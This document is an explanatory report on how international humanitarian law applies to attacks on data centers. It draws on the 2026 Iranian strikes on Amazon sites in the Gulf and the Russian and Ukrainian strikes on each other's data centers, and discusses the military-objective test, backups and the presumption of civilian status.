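# Data centers as military targets under international humanitarian law

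## Which rules govern an attack on a data center?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or *jus in bello*, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It has no rule written for data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind banking, messaging, web services and artificial intelligence (AI), so an attack on one falls under the same general rules as an attack on a bridge or a warehouse. How those rules apply to data centers rarely mattered in practice until March 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon sites in the Gulf. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes this as the first documented case of a military operation that deliberately targeted commercial data centers.

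### How a data center works

The smallest working unit in a data center is the server, which *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) compares to a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. Servers sit in racks that supply them with power and connect them to one another and to the internet. Electricity usually arrives from the public grid at high voltage, and large sites have a substation to convert it. If the grid fails, batteries take over, and diesel generators start if the outage lasts more than a couple of minutes. The computers use 70 to 90 percent of the power, and most of the rest drives the cooling system, which carries heat out of the server halls in air or water. Fiber-optic lines link the site to the wider network. An attacker could therefore stop the servers without hitting them by cutting off power, cooling or connections, although the backup equipment is meant to make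 this difficult.

Specialists call a data center's processing power "compute". AI uses it for training and inference. Training builds a model by running vast numbers of calculations over data, on thousands of specialized chips connected by very fast links. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a question or sort images. Pilz and Heim point out that AI clusters are hard to tell from ordinary ones unless one knows which chips they contain, because both use similar buildings and servers. It is even harder to tell from outside whose work the machines are doing.

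A data center often serves many customers at once. Some companies run buildings for their own use, while others rent space in a shared building and install their own hardware there. A cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google also owns the hardware and rents out compute over the internet. Each customer, or tenant, gets what looks like a private computer with its own access controls, but the physical machine may be serving several tenants who don't know about each other. This arrangement, which engineers call logical separation, keeps tenants from reading each other's files but does not protect their data from an explosion or a fire. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the Gulf strikes published in March 2026 by the online law journal, notes that a physical attack is unlikely to damage one server and spare the others in the same building.

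Some military computing is physically separated from civilian computing. The Intercept (2026) reported that Oracle operates facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia specifically for the Pentagon, and that Amazon offers the Pentagon dedicated cloud regions at undisclosed locations.

A cloud region is a group of data centers in one part of the world. Providers divide it into availability zones, each with one or more data centers and separate power and networks, so that the region can keep running if it loses a zone. A tenant who keeps copies in several zones can move its work to the surviving machines (failover), but one who has paid for only one zone may lose everything in it. Destroying one building can therefore cause minor disruption for some customers and severe losses for others, whether they are armies or hospitals.

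### Whether to fight and how to fight

Two separate bodies of law apply when one state bombs another. Jus ad bellum governs whether a state may use force. Its main source is the United Nations Charter, which forbids force between states except in self-defense or with Security Council authorization. IHL governs conduct once force is in use, and it applies equally to the state that broke the Charter and the state defending itself.

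This is because the two bodies of law have different purposes, according to *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that states have entrusted with spreading knowledge of IHL and preparing its development. Jus ad bellum is meant to preserve peace between states, whereas IHL is meant to protect the victims of war, regardless of who started it or why. If the protection of civilians depended on which side had the better cause, each government would claim that its cause released it from the rules.

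A state that has started an illegal war may still, under IHL, strike a data center that is a lawful target, while a state acting in lawful self-defense can break IHL by bombing one that serves only civilians. The analysis in Just Security leaves aside whether Iran had any right to use force against the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, since the answer does not affect whether the Amazon buildings were lawful targets.

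### When the law starts to apply

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified, apply to declared war and to "any other armed conflict" between states, but they do not define "armed conflict". The usual definition comes from the 1995 *Tadić* case, in which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that an international armed conflict exists when states resort to armed force against each other.

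On the ICRC's reading, a single attack by one state on another is enough to start an armed conflict between them. The force need not reach any particular intensity, the other state need not fire back, and the target may be infrastructure as well as the army. A missile or bomb that one state deliberately sends into another state's data center clearly qualifies. A mistaken strike does not start an armed conflict, and neither does violence by private persons who are not acting for a state. The law is unsettled on whether a cyber operation can start one if it disables computers without physical effects comparable to those of ordinary weapons.

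This matters for proposals to police AI development by force. Suppose several governments agree to limit the training of powerful AI systems, and one of them bombs a site in a country that has ignored the limits. The attacker would probably call the raid enforcement, but under the ICRC's approach, neither its motive nor the raid's legality under the UN Charter affects whether humanitarian law applies. According to the ICRC's 1952 commentary, the drafters of the Geneva Conventions chose the words "armed conflict" partly because a state can always pretend that it is "merely engaging in a police action".

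In January 2026 American forces attacked targets in Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in less than half an hour. The US attorney general presented the operation as law enforcement. Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* concludes that an international armed conflict nonetheless began, because whether one exists depends on the facts. The same reasoning would apply to a short raid on a foreign AI site. Genuine consent from the territory's government would change the analysis, but a government willing to consent could shut down a data center by simpler means.

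Some lawyers do not accept that one strike is enough to start an armed conflict. A committee of the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, concluded in its *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (2010) that armed conflict requires "fighting of some intensity", even between sovereign states. The committee relied mainly on the practice of governments, which do not usually treat clashes between their forces at disputed borders as armed conflict. It also worried that a low threshold makes it too easy for governments to claim the powers that come with armed conflict, such as killing without warning and detention without trial. Critics answer that a high threshold leaves people unprotected, because a soldier captured in the first minutes of fighting needs prisoner-of-war status whether or not a larger war follows.

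Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026), in *Beginning of International Armed Conflict in the Case of Targeted Killing*, treat the single-strike view as the majority position but reject it for the killing of a state's military personnel in a third country. Their own test requires a military operation in the territory of the attacked state without its consent, so a strike on a data center inside that state would meet it. They also report that the association's committee conceded that IHL could cover a significant one-sided first strike even where no armed conflict existed.

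A government that bombed an AI site once and then stopped would therefore have a weak case that the targeting rules did not apply. It might not benefit from winning that argument, because the rules on police force apply outside armed conflict. These permit lethal force only against an immediate threat of death or serious injury, which data center workers are unlikely to pose.

### Treaty, custom and the manuals

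The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977). It binds only the states that have joined it. Russia and Ukraine have, so it governs their attacks on each other's data centers. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined. The Dutch Treaty Database lists the United Arab Emirates as a party, but this does not give Iran any obligations under the treaty.

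Customary law binds Iran, Israel and the United States. It consists of rules that arise from the general practice of states when states accept that practice as law. On the central points, it differs little from the Protocol. The ban on attacking civilian objects, the limit on civilian harm and the duty to take precautions are all custom as well as treaty law, and the United States accepts the Protocol's definition of a lawful target as customary. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (July 2026), Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, cites a study group that saw no reason to think states outside the Protocol have more latitude under that definition.

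The rules differ among states in some details. The Protocol strongly protects nuclear power stations against attacks that could release radiation, for example, while states outside it owe only the "particular care" that customary law requires. The United States also interprets the common definition of a military objective more broadly than most states do, to include objects whose revenue pays for a war.

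Customary law has no official text, so lawyers rely on a few compilations, not all of which carry the same weight. The ICRC's study of customary IHL sets out numbered rules and the practice that supports them. States and courts often refer to the ICRC's work, and Askary and Hosseinnejad argue that its interpretations may deserve special weight. But the ICRC cannot create customary law by itself, and governments dispute some of its conclusions.

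The US Department of Defense first issued its Law of War Manual in June 2015. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* describes it as "authoritative legal guidance" for the department's personnel. The manual is good evidence of what the United States believes the law is, but other states don't have to follow it. It was also written by a military that conducts operations. When the department announced an update in 2023, it stressed that the law does not stop commanders from acting quickly on good-faith assessments.

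Two other works come from experts rather than governments and have force only as far as their reasoning persuades. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, written by experts in their personal capacity, applies existing international law to cyber operations. States accept some parts of it and reject others. *Military objectives*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Tallinn, reproduces a French statement that openly departs from the Manual on how to treat an object whose military use is in doubt. The International Law Association's study group on the conduct of hostilities, which included Schmitt, published its report on targeting in 2017. That report is separate from the 2010 committee report on the meaning of armed conflict.

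### From "attack" to a lawful strike

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word. A state that strikes back at an invader is therefore carrying out attacks, and each one must satisfy the targeting rules.

A drone or missile strike on a data center is clearly an attack under international humanitarian law, but it is less clear which cyber operations are. Switzerland counts as attacks at least those that can reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. Germany does not require physical damage. In its view, harmful effects on computer systems or the information in them can be enough, but breaking into a network and copying data is not. Governments might therefore disagree about whether a cyber operation that shut down a data center without damaging its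 machines was an attack.

Under the law of targeting, every object is either a military objective or a civilian object. In short, a military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage. All other objects are civilian, and there is no list of them. "Dual-use", the everyday term for objects that serve both civilians and armed forces, is not a third legal category. Schmitt points out that calling an object "critical" or "essential" does not settle whether it is a military objective either. He adds that an attacker must assess the individual target, not the sector to which it belongs. A state therefore cannot attack a data center simply because it is part of the enemy's cloud industry.

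Lawyers first ask whether the data center is a civilian object or a military objective. If it is a civilian object, attacking it is unlawful, however few people the attack would hurt. If it is a military objective, the proportionality rule still prohibits the attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions, which include verifying the target, choosing means that reduce civilian harm and, where circumstances permit, giving a warning.

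In practice, the steps do not follow this order of legal reasoning. Verification is one of the precautions, but it has to come before anyone can say whether the building is a military objective or a civilian object. It may be the hardest step for a shared data center, because the cloud company and its tenants hold most of the facts that determine the building's status.

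## Which data centers have been attacked in war, and what followed?

Armed forces attacked data centers in two wars in 2026. In March, Iran hit Amazon sites in the Gulf in retaliation for the American and Israeli bombing campaign against it. In the fall, Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centers. Most information about the damage comes from the companies that own the sites, which have commercial reasons to say little. The attackers mostly explained their strikes in a sentence or two.

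### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

On March 1 Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, but Iran may not have aimed at it. Amazon said a drone had struck "in close proximity" to the building, according to Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which copies the company's status feed. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Some other accounts count all three sites as hit.

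Sources also disagree about the timing. RUSI places the UAE strikes before sunrise on March 1 and the damage in Bahrain later the same morning. But in its first notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, Amazon said that "objects" had struck a UAE site at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (4:30 p.m. in Dubai). A notice from the cloud networking company Alkira, *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), gives Amazon's start time for the errors in Bahrain as 9:56 p.m. Pacific time on March 1 (almost 9 a.m. on March 2 in Bahrain). Amazon's times are probably more reliable because it was monitoring its own equipment.

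The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the machines, and in some places the water used to fight the fires did further damage. Amazon said that two of the three availability zones in its UAE region, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3, were "significantly impaired". The third kept running, although some services there faltered because they depended on the other two. In Bahrain, one zone lost power, and Amazon shifted traffic for most services to the remaining zones.

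Failover therefore largely worked in Bahrain but not in the UAE. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, explains that the standard backup arrangements failed because several zones went down at once. 404 Media reported that around 60 AWS services were down. Amazon's list included EC2 (virtual computer rental), S3 (file storage) and DynamoDB (a database service).

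Many ordinary businesses depended on these services. Abuwasel lists outages at three banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), the payment platforms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake and the ride-hailing platform Careem. Many exposed companies had no significant presence in the Middle East and had not realized that some of their computing ran there.

By March 3, customers in the UAE region could save new files and retrieve them. Access to older files remained unreliable, and Amazon said full recovery depended on restoring the damaged infrastructure. It advised customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region.

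### Iran's reasons, claims and threats

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army, claimed responsibility. RUSI considers it highly likely that the strikes in the UAE were deliberate, because the drones could easily hit something as large as a data center and Iran had been striking other Gulf targets fairly precisely.

Accounts of the motive differ. According to The Intercept, Iranian state television said the aim was to highlight "the role of these centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". RUSI says the Guards told state media that they wanted to identify that role, which implies that they did not already know it. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Guards attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. According to Abuwasel, Iranian state media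 also argued that American forces relied on Amazon's cloud to run AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, to analyze intelligence and simulate warfare. It is not publicly known whether the damaged buildings were used for any military work.

Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft facilities, but Microsoft denied any hits or outages. On March 11 Tasnim, an Iranian news agency that The Intercept calls quasi-official, listed dozens of sites in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". RUSI reports that the Guards' "legitimate targets" included offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. On March 31 Iran again threatened technology companies by name.

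The reported American or Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran are much less well documented than those on Amazon. RUSI mentions physical and cyber attacks by the two countries on Iran's digital infrastructure, but it doesn't identify a data center, a date or the extent of any damage.

### The loss of the Bahrain region

On March 24, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) cited a Reuters report of a second disruption to the Bahrain region that month, linked to drone activity. Amazon's public status page did not list it as a new event. It is unclear whether the second disruption caused further physical damage, because Amazon's later account mentions only damage to one zone in March and the "disruption" of a second zone in April.

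The April disruption made Amazon's whole Bahrain region unavailable. Amazon blamed the conflict for the damage but did not explain in its notices what happened to the second zone. It said the damage went beyond what services spread across several zones "are designed to withstand". A customer in Bahrain could therefore have followed the usual advice to keep copies in two zones and still lost access to both.

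At the end of April, Amazon said it would take several months to restore its operations in both countries, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Amazon had also stopped billing customers there. On May 6, the database company MongoDB told customers who run databases on AWS that work hosted in Bahrain was not operational and that they could not move it elsewhere. For data held only in Bahrain, there were "currently no recovery options available", according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

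On September 15, about six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore access to resources and data hosted only in mec1-az2, one of the two badly damaged zones in the UAE, or to anything hosted only in the Bahrain region. It was still working on the other UAE zones. Most customers had by then resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they had copied in time. In Bahrain, Amazon had urged customers to leave after the first zone was damaged, and most did so before the second zone failed. Amazon did not say in its notices how much data was lost or whose it was.

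### Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centers

Russia began the exchange of strikes in the fall. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports that Russian forces damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies between late September and October 8. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) dates the start of the campaign to mid-September, possibly because it also counts attacks on other digital infrastructure.

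The strikes disrupted internet access and television broadcasts in Ukraine, according to *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Ukraine kept critical data on servers in allied European countries, which helped limit the damage. Russia's Defense Ministry called the strikes "a forced digital detox", a taunt that identifies no military purpose.

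Overnight on October 7–8, Ukrainian drones set fire to a data center in Sasovo, in Russia's Ryazan region, that belongs to Yandex, the country's leading internet company. It was Ukraine's first known strike on a Russian data center in this exchange. The site shut down completely, and no one was hurt. Dnipro Osint, a group that analyzes public images and data, estimated that the fire had destroyed a third of the site.

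The target was not obvious at first. Feoktistov (2026), in *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner*, notes that the Sasovo site stands next to the workshops of Sasta, a machinery manufacturer that works for Russia's defense industry. Yandex at first acknowledged only a power outage, much as Amazon had first described the damage in Bahrain as a "localized power issue". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, removed most of the doubt the same day when he told journalists that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and still was, and added, "We hit back." He said he could not give all the details, and in the remarks that Meduza quotes he does not mention any military use of the building.

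Yandex moved work from Sasovo to its other sites, which it said were operating normally. But the monitoring group NetBlocks found that connectivity on Yandex's network had fallen to about 70 percent of its usual level (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). Users reported problems with the classified-ads site Avito, the mobile operator MegaFon, Russian Railways, T-Bank and Yandex's file storage.

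On October 9, drones hit a second Yandex site, in Kaluga. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the FP-1 drones used in the strike, said the attack had disabled several of the site's modules and that the site was Yandex's largest data center, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. Yandex confirmed damage to part of the infrastructure but not a complete shutdown.

Ukraine struck a third Yandex data center, in Vladimir, overnight on October 10–11. "The data center has shut down completely, and the remaining infrastructure is unstable," Yandex said (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). According to ABC News, the company had run drills for the loss of one of its six data centers, but not for three strikes in four days. As in the UAE, the backup arrangements depended on most of the system surviving.

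After the Yandex strikes, more than 30 of the company's services were temporarily unavailable. Feoktistov reports that people could not reach their bank accounts through Yandex Pay and that photos disappeared from their online storage. Yandex apps also failed in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan after the Vladimir strike. No employees at the three sites were injured.

Ukraine then struck data centers that serve other companies. On October 14 it hit a data center and AI hub in Balakovo, in the Saratov region, that serves Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. On October 18 it hit a data center in St. Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte. Yandex had suggested that its stranded customers move to other providers, including VK Cloud, which belongs to the same group as VKontakte. It is not clear whether any had moved to the St. Petersburg data center. Neither Sberbank nor VKontakte has said much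 about the damage.

By October 22 the Associated Press was reporting lasting disruption to banking, online shopping, ride-hailing and location services across Russia, and to AI chatbots. Commercial courts (called arbitration courts in Russia) had reportedly canceled or postponed hearings, and their staff had trouble accessing databases. Most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years. The AP also described data centers as even easier targets than oil refineries, because they are huge buildings full of servers and a drone with a fairly small explosive charge can do lasting damage.

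Maksut Shadayev, Russia's minister for digital development, called the attacks "unprecedented" and said that the Defense Ministry would help protect Yandex's other facilities.

### The AI supercomputers

Two of the Yandex sites held the company's three supercomputers, which it used to train large AI models. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. In the June 2026 edition of the TOP500, a public ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, Chervonenkis was 101st, Galushkin 134th and Lyapunov 161st. Chervonenkis had been 19th before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it was still Russia's most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputer.

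Four computing specialists interviewed by the science publication T-invariant were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (October 15, 2026) explains their reasoning. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which fans draw in through filters. During a fire, the fans can carry soot onto circuit boards that the flames never reach. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so it can cause short circuits. Smoke can also corrode the metal. According to the article, cleaning the equipment could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because they are in short supply.

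Yandex, however, said on October 26 that the attacks had not damaged any of its three supercomputers and that it had moved them all to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). It said the machines would continue to run its services and train its language models.

Neither account is clearly more reliable. The specialists reasoned from the design of the cooling system, but some of Yandex's halls may have had liquid cooling, which copes better with smoke. Yandex had access to the machines, but it also had customers to reassure. Both accounts agree that the supercomputers had stopped working. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the machines would rejoin its services "once brought back online". Even by Yandex's account, the strikes had kept all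 three out of use for about two weeks or more.

The wider effect on Russian AI is also uncertain. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the AP that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) is more restrained, and notes that the industry was already struggling to get enough chips and electricity before the strikes.

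### Recovery in November and December

No new strike on a data center was widely reported in November or early December, and the main news was about recovery. On November 10, Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in its cloud. The other 2.84 percent was permanently lost, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The company blamed critical damage to equipment and the affected customers' lack of backups on its platform.

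The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* that some Russian companies have started looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. Their options are limited because Russian rules prohibit storing Russian citizens' data abroad.

Individual users have fared better than the cloud customers without backups. By December 2, Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Disk, its online storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

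## When does military use make a data center a lawful target?

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets out a two-part test for a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. An attacker must also gain "a definite military advantage" by destroying, capturing or neutralizing it in "the circumstances ruling at the time". Neutralizing an object means putting it out of action without necessarily destroying it, for example by disabling a data center's network links. Schmitt points out in Just Security that an attacker must establish each part separately. A data center that helps the enemy's army is still a civilian object if putting it out of action would bring no military advantage.

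### Why present use usually decides

An object contributes to military action by its nature if it is inherently military, like a fighter aircraft. Such an object remains a target even when nobody is using it. An ordinary commercial data center is not inherently military. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at the US Military Academy, write in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that a data center's buildings, cooling and backup power are unlikely to qualify by nature unless they are an integral part of military infrastructure. That exception might cover facilities that serve only the armed forces, such as those Oracle operates for the Pentagon.

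Location rarely matters either. A bridge can qualify by location if its loss would cut off the enemy's supplies, but a data center's location matters mainly when it is on a base or in another secure military area. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, give the example of a site close to the forces it serves, so that data travels a shorter distance.

Purpose means intended future use. An attacker who relies on it needs reliable evidence that the enemy will put the site to military use, and the mere possibility is not enough.

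For most commercial sites, the remaining criterion is use, meaning the work the machines are doing at the time of the attack. How much civilian work they also do does not affect this part of the test. In Schmitt's example, a power plant that supplies a military command post contributes to military action even if civilians consume nearly all of its electricity. A data center with one military tenant among thousands could meet the requirement in the same way, although lawyers disagree about how to treat the civilian parts of a shared building.

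They also disagree about how close the contribution must be to the fighting. The US Law of War Manual says that it need not be "direct" or "proximate", while the International Law Association's study group requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". In their Just Security analysis of the Gulf strikes, Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt quote both and consider the threshold relatively low. However, the contribution cannot be speculative, and it must support what the enemy's forces do, including their logistics. Most states do not accept that paying taxes to a government at war is enough.

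Armed forces already use commercial data centers for a good deal of military work. The Israeli military reportedly used Microsoft's Azure cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone conversations and to run an OpenAI language model. In the fall of 2025, Microsoft cut off access for Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. Israel has also used Amazon's cloud, partly for its AI services. Moffet and Travers describe StormCloud, which Britain's Ministry of Defence has been developing with Microsoft and Amazon since 2021. It connects soldiers with commanders, warships, reconnaissance drones and AI programs that identify targets. NATO signed a deal with Google in November 2025 for a similar secure service.

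These arrangements show that armies depend on commercial clouds, but they show little about individual sites. Even the report about Azure identifies only a country, not a building.

### Definite advantage and the return to civilian status

The US manual defines "definite" as "concrete and perceptible" rather than hypothetical or speculative, and adds that the advantage need not be immediate. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol rules out attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages", and says that those who order an attack must have enough information to judge whether the advantage is definite. The advantage must also be military, so frightening the public or damaging the economy does not count.

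An attacker can usually meet this requirement if the object is in military use. For example, destroying a warehouse full of drone parts stops their delivery to the front. The requirement also limits how long an object remains a target. Schmitt explains that a civilian object that has become a military objective regains its civilian status when the military use ends, unless there are reasonable grounds to expect further military use.

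This can happen quickly in a data center, because a tenant with a copy of its systems elsewhere may be able to switch sites within minutes. It can also happen invisibly. While Azure servers held intelligence that Israeli analysts were using, the building that housed them probably met both parts of the test. Once Microsoft had withdrawn the unit's access, the building would have been a civilian object again, unless it had other military users. It would have looked the same from outside on both days. (An attack there would also have struck a country outside the war, which raises separate questions about neutrality and jus ad bellum.)

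### From stored intelligence to army payroll

Storing military intelligence clearly counts as an effective contribution, according to Klonowska and Schmitt. Whether destroying that intelligence would bring a definite advantage depends on whether the enemy still needs it and has other copies. Destroying satellite images that planners consult every day would bring a greater advantage than destroying the archive of a finished campaign.

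The argument for attack is stronger if the site runs inference for target selection, for example by sorting drone footage and proposing what to strike. Losing those machines would disrupt operations in progress. The enemy may also struggle to move the work far away, because distance delays the results. Klonowska and Schmitt have little doubt that such a site is a military objective.

Army payroll is a harder case. Klonowska and Schmitt say that a data center would not contribute to military action if it merely stored the personnel records of civilian officials with no part in military capabilities, such as the park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers. Soldiers do have a part in military capabilities, and an army that stopped paying them might eventually fight less well. On the US manual's looser reading, that could be enough for an effective contribution. But a late payday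 does not stop an operation, and any effect on morale would be psychological and uncertain, so an attacker probably could not show a definite military advantage.

Suppose a site trained a military AI model last year and the army now runs the model elsewhere. Destroying the machines that trained the model would not take it out of service, because the finished model is a set of files. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that a data center is a lawful target only if the enemy is using it now or plans to use it, so past training is not enough. A site that still retrains or updates the model is in current military use.

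A contract between a cloud company and an army does not make all the company's buildings targets. Klonowska and Schmitt consider the contract itself irrelevant, since the building must actually serve the armed forces. Alcala and Nasu accept a contract as a possible indicator of intended future use, but they are referring to a contract that provides for military use of the equipment in question. An agreement that lets an army buy computing anywhere in a company's network does not show which machines the army will use.

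### Does a backup copy protect the site?

If the enemy has good backups, it is not obvious what an attacker gains by destroying one data center.

Klonowska and Schmitt argue that the attacker still gains a definite advantage, but a smaller one. Its size then matters under the proportionality rule. Alcala and Nasu think there may be no definite advantage at all. For example, destroying a server that holds sensitive military satellite imagery might not offer the advantage the law requires if the same images are stored in several other places. They say the same of highly valuable computers when the enemy has several alternatives. UNIDIR, by contrast, says that the assessment "must be independent of the existence of redundancy measures".

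UNIDIR does not explain why. One possible reason is that an army could otherwise shield its data by copying it widely, since no single copy would matter as long as the others survived. Attackers also rarely know what backups the enemy has. But backups are part of "the circumstances ruling at the time". If an attacker could ignore them, it could claim the full value of disabling a military system it knew would keep running after the strike.

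Alcala and Nasu's view fits the text better. During the first Bahrain outage, for example, a military tenant with working copies in all of Amazon's zones there would have lost very little.

This view creates a problem when attacks are repeated. Suppose an army keeps identical intelligence files at four sites. If each site is protected because the other three exist, an attacker can never lawfully begin to destroy them, even though losing all four would badly hurt the army. The attacker might answer that it intends to strike all four and that each strike is a necessary step. That answer is reasonable if the plan is real and the attacker can carry it out. Otherwise, the advantage of the first strike is hypothetical.

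Klonowska and Schmitt avoid this problem because they count even the first strike as an advantage. They can also point out that "definite" describes certainty, not size, so a small advantage can be definite. Their argument works well for computing power, because destroying a hall full of chips leaves the enemy with fewer chips and the surviving sites with more work. After the third strike on Yandex, its remaining sites could not keep all its services running.

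The argument is weaker for stored files. Klonowska and Schmitt themselves say that damaging one of several storage sites would probably bring a "minimal" advantage, because the enemy could easily recover the data. If an army restores its files within an hour, it has hardly suffered a concrete and perceptible loss.

Backups are probably best treated as evidence of what a strike would achieve. Complete copies that take over at once may leave the attacker with no definite military advantage, while partial or slow ones only reduce the advantage. Backup arrangements can also fail, as Amazon's standard ones did in the UAE, so their existence alone doesn't show that a strike would achieve nothing.

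If a site with good backups does not qualify as a military objective under Article 52(2), nobody may attack it, even when the attack would hurt no one. If it does qualify, only the proportionality rule and the duty to take precautions protect it. That protection is weaker under the approach of the United States and Israel, which do not count damage to the civilian parts of a building that is itself a military objective.

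### How sure must the attacker be?

Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object is in military use must presume that it is not. The US Law of War Manual rejected any such legal duty from 2015 until 2023. It argued, among other things, that a presumption could encourage defenders to neglect their own duty to separate military objectives from civilians. The revised manual recognizes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives", as the Pentagon's general counsel explained in Just Security.

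The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* examines whether the presumption is part of customary law and raises questions about whether adopting it was wise. Its customary status matters for Iran because Iran has not joined the Protocol. Klonowska and Schmitt describe the presumption as the prevailing view.

No rule sets a percentage of certainty that an attacker must reach. Klonowska and Schmitt say that whether an attacker is certain enough depends on the value of the intended effect, the chance of achieving it, the degree of uncertainty and the harm to civilians if the attacker has misidentified the target. For the same military gain, then, an attacker needs better evidence against a data center that supports hospitals and banks than against one with few civilian users. Klonowska and Schmitt cite the appeals judgment in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, for the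 rule that an attack with too little certainty is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

Evidence about how a cloud data center is used is hard to get. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu 2026) explains that providers move work between sites according to demand and speed, and that outsiders cannot tell which data or programs a particular site is processing. Providers keep this information from outsiders for security and commercial reasons. An intelligence service might learn more by breaking into the provider's network or recruiting an employee, but satellite photographs will not show who the building's tenants are.

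Buzatu worries that attackers will respond to this difficulty by treating any commercial data center with some military function as simply military. But under the presumption of civilian status, an attacker that lacks enough information about a specific facility must treat it as civilian.

### The Wildberries warehouses

The same problem of evidence arose in Ukraine's campaign against Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. On July 18, 2026, Ukrainian drones struck two of its warehouses and killed eight employees. By late August, Ukraine had hit more than twenty. Zelensky said the warehouses supplied "sanctioned components for drone production and navigation equipment". The Kremlin said they were purely civilian.

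Schmitt, who wrote about the first two strikes, did not try to decide whether Zelensky was right. He reasoned that if a warehouse regularly passed components to military users, its present use made an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it could interrupt deliveries. If it held ordinary electronics that the military had not bought, it was still a civilian object, and the chance that some of the stock would later reach a drone workshop was too speculative to change that.

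Some evidence comes from Meduza's *Ukraine says online retail giant Wildberries helps supply Russia’s military* (2026). Its journalists searched 77 Telegram and VK channels and communities for appeals to buy particular Wildberries products for Russian forces. After removing duplicates, they counted 1,882 listings over four years, worth about 18.6 million rubles. Medical supplies were the most common, but volunteers also ordered body armor, radios and drone parts. Until the strikes began, Wildberries had a section of its website for goods intended for the war.

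Meduza counted only public posts with direct links to products, so the true total must be higher. But it found no information that Russia's Defense Ministry used the company systematically. The same channels contained almost as many links to products on Ozon, a rival retailer that Ukraine had not attacked.

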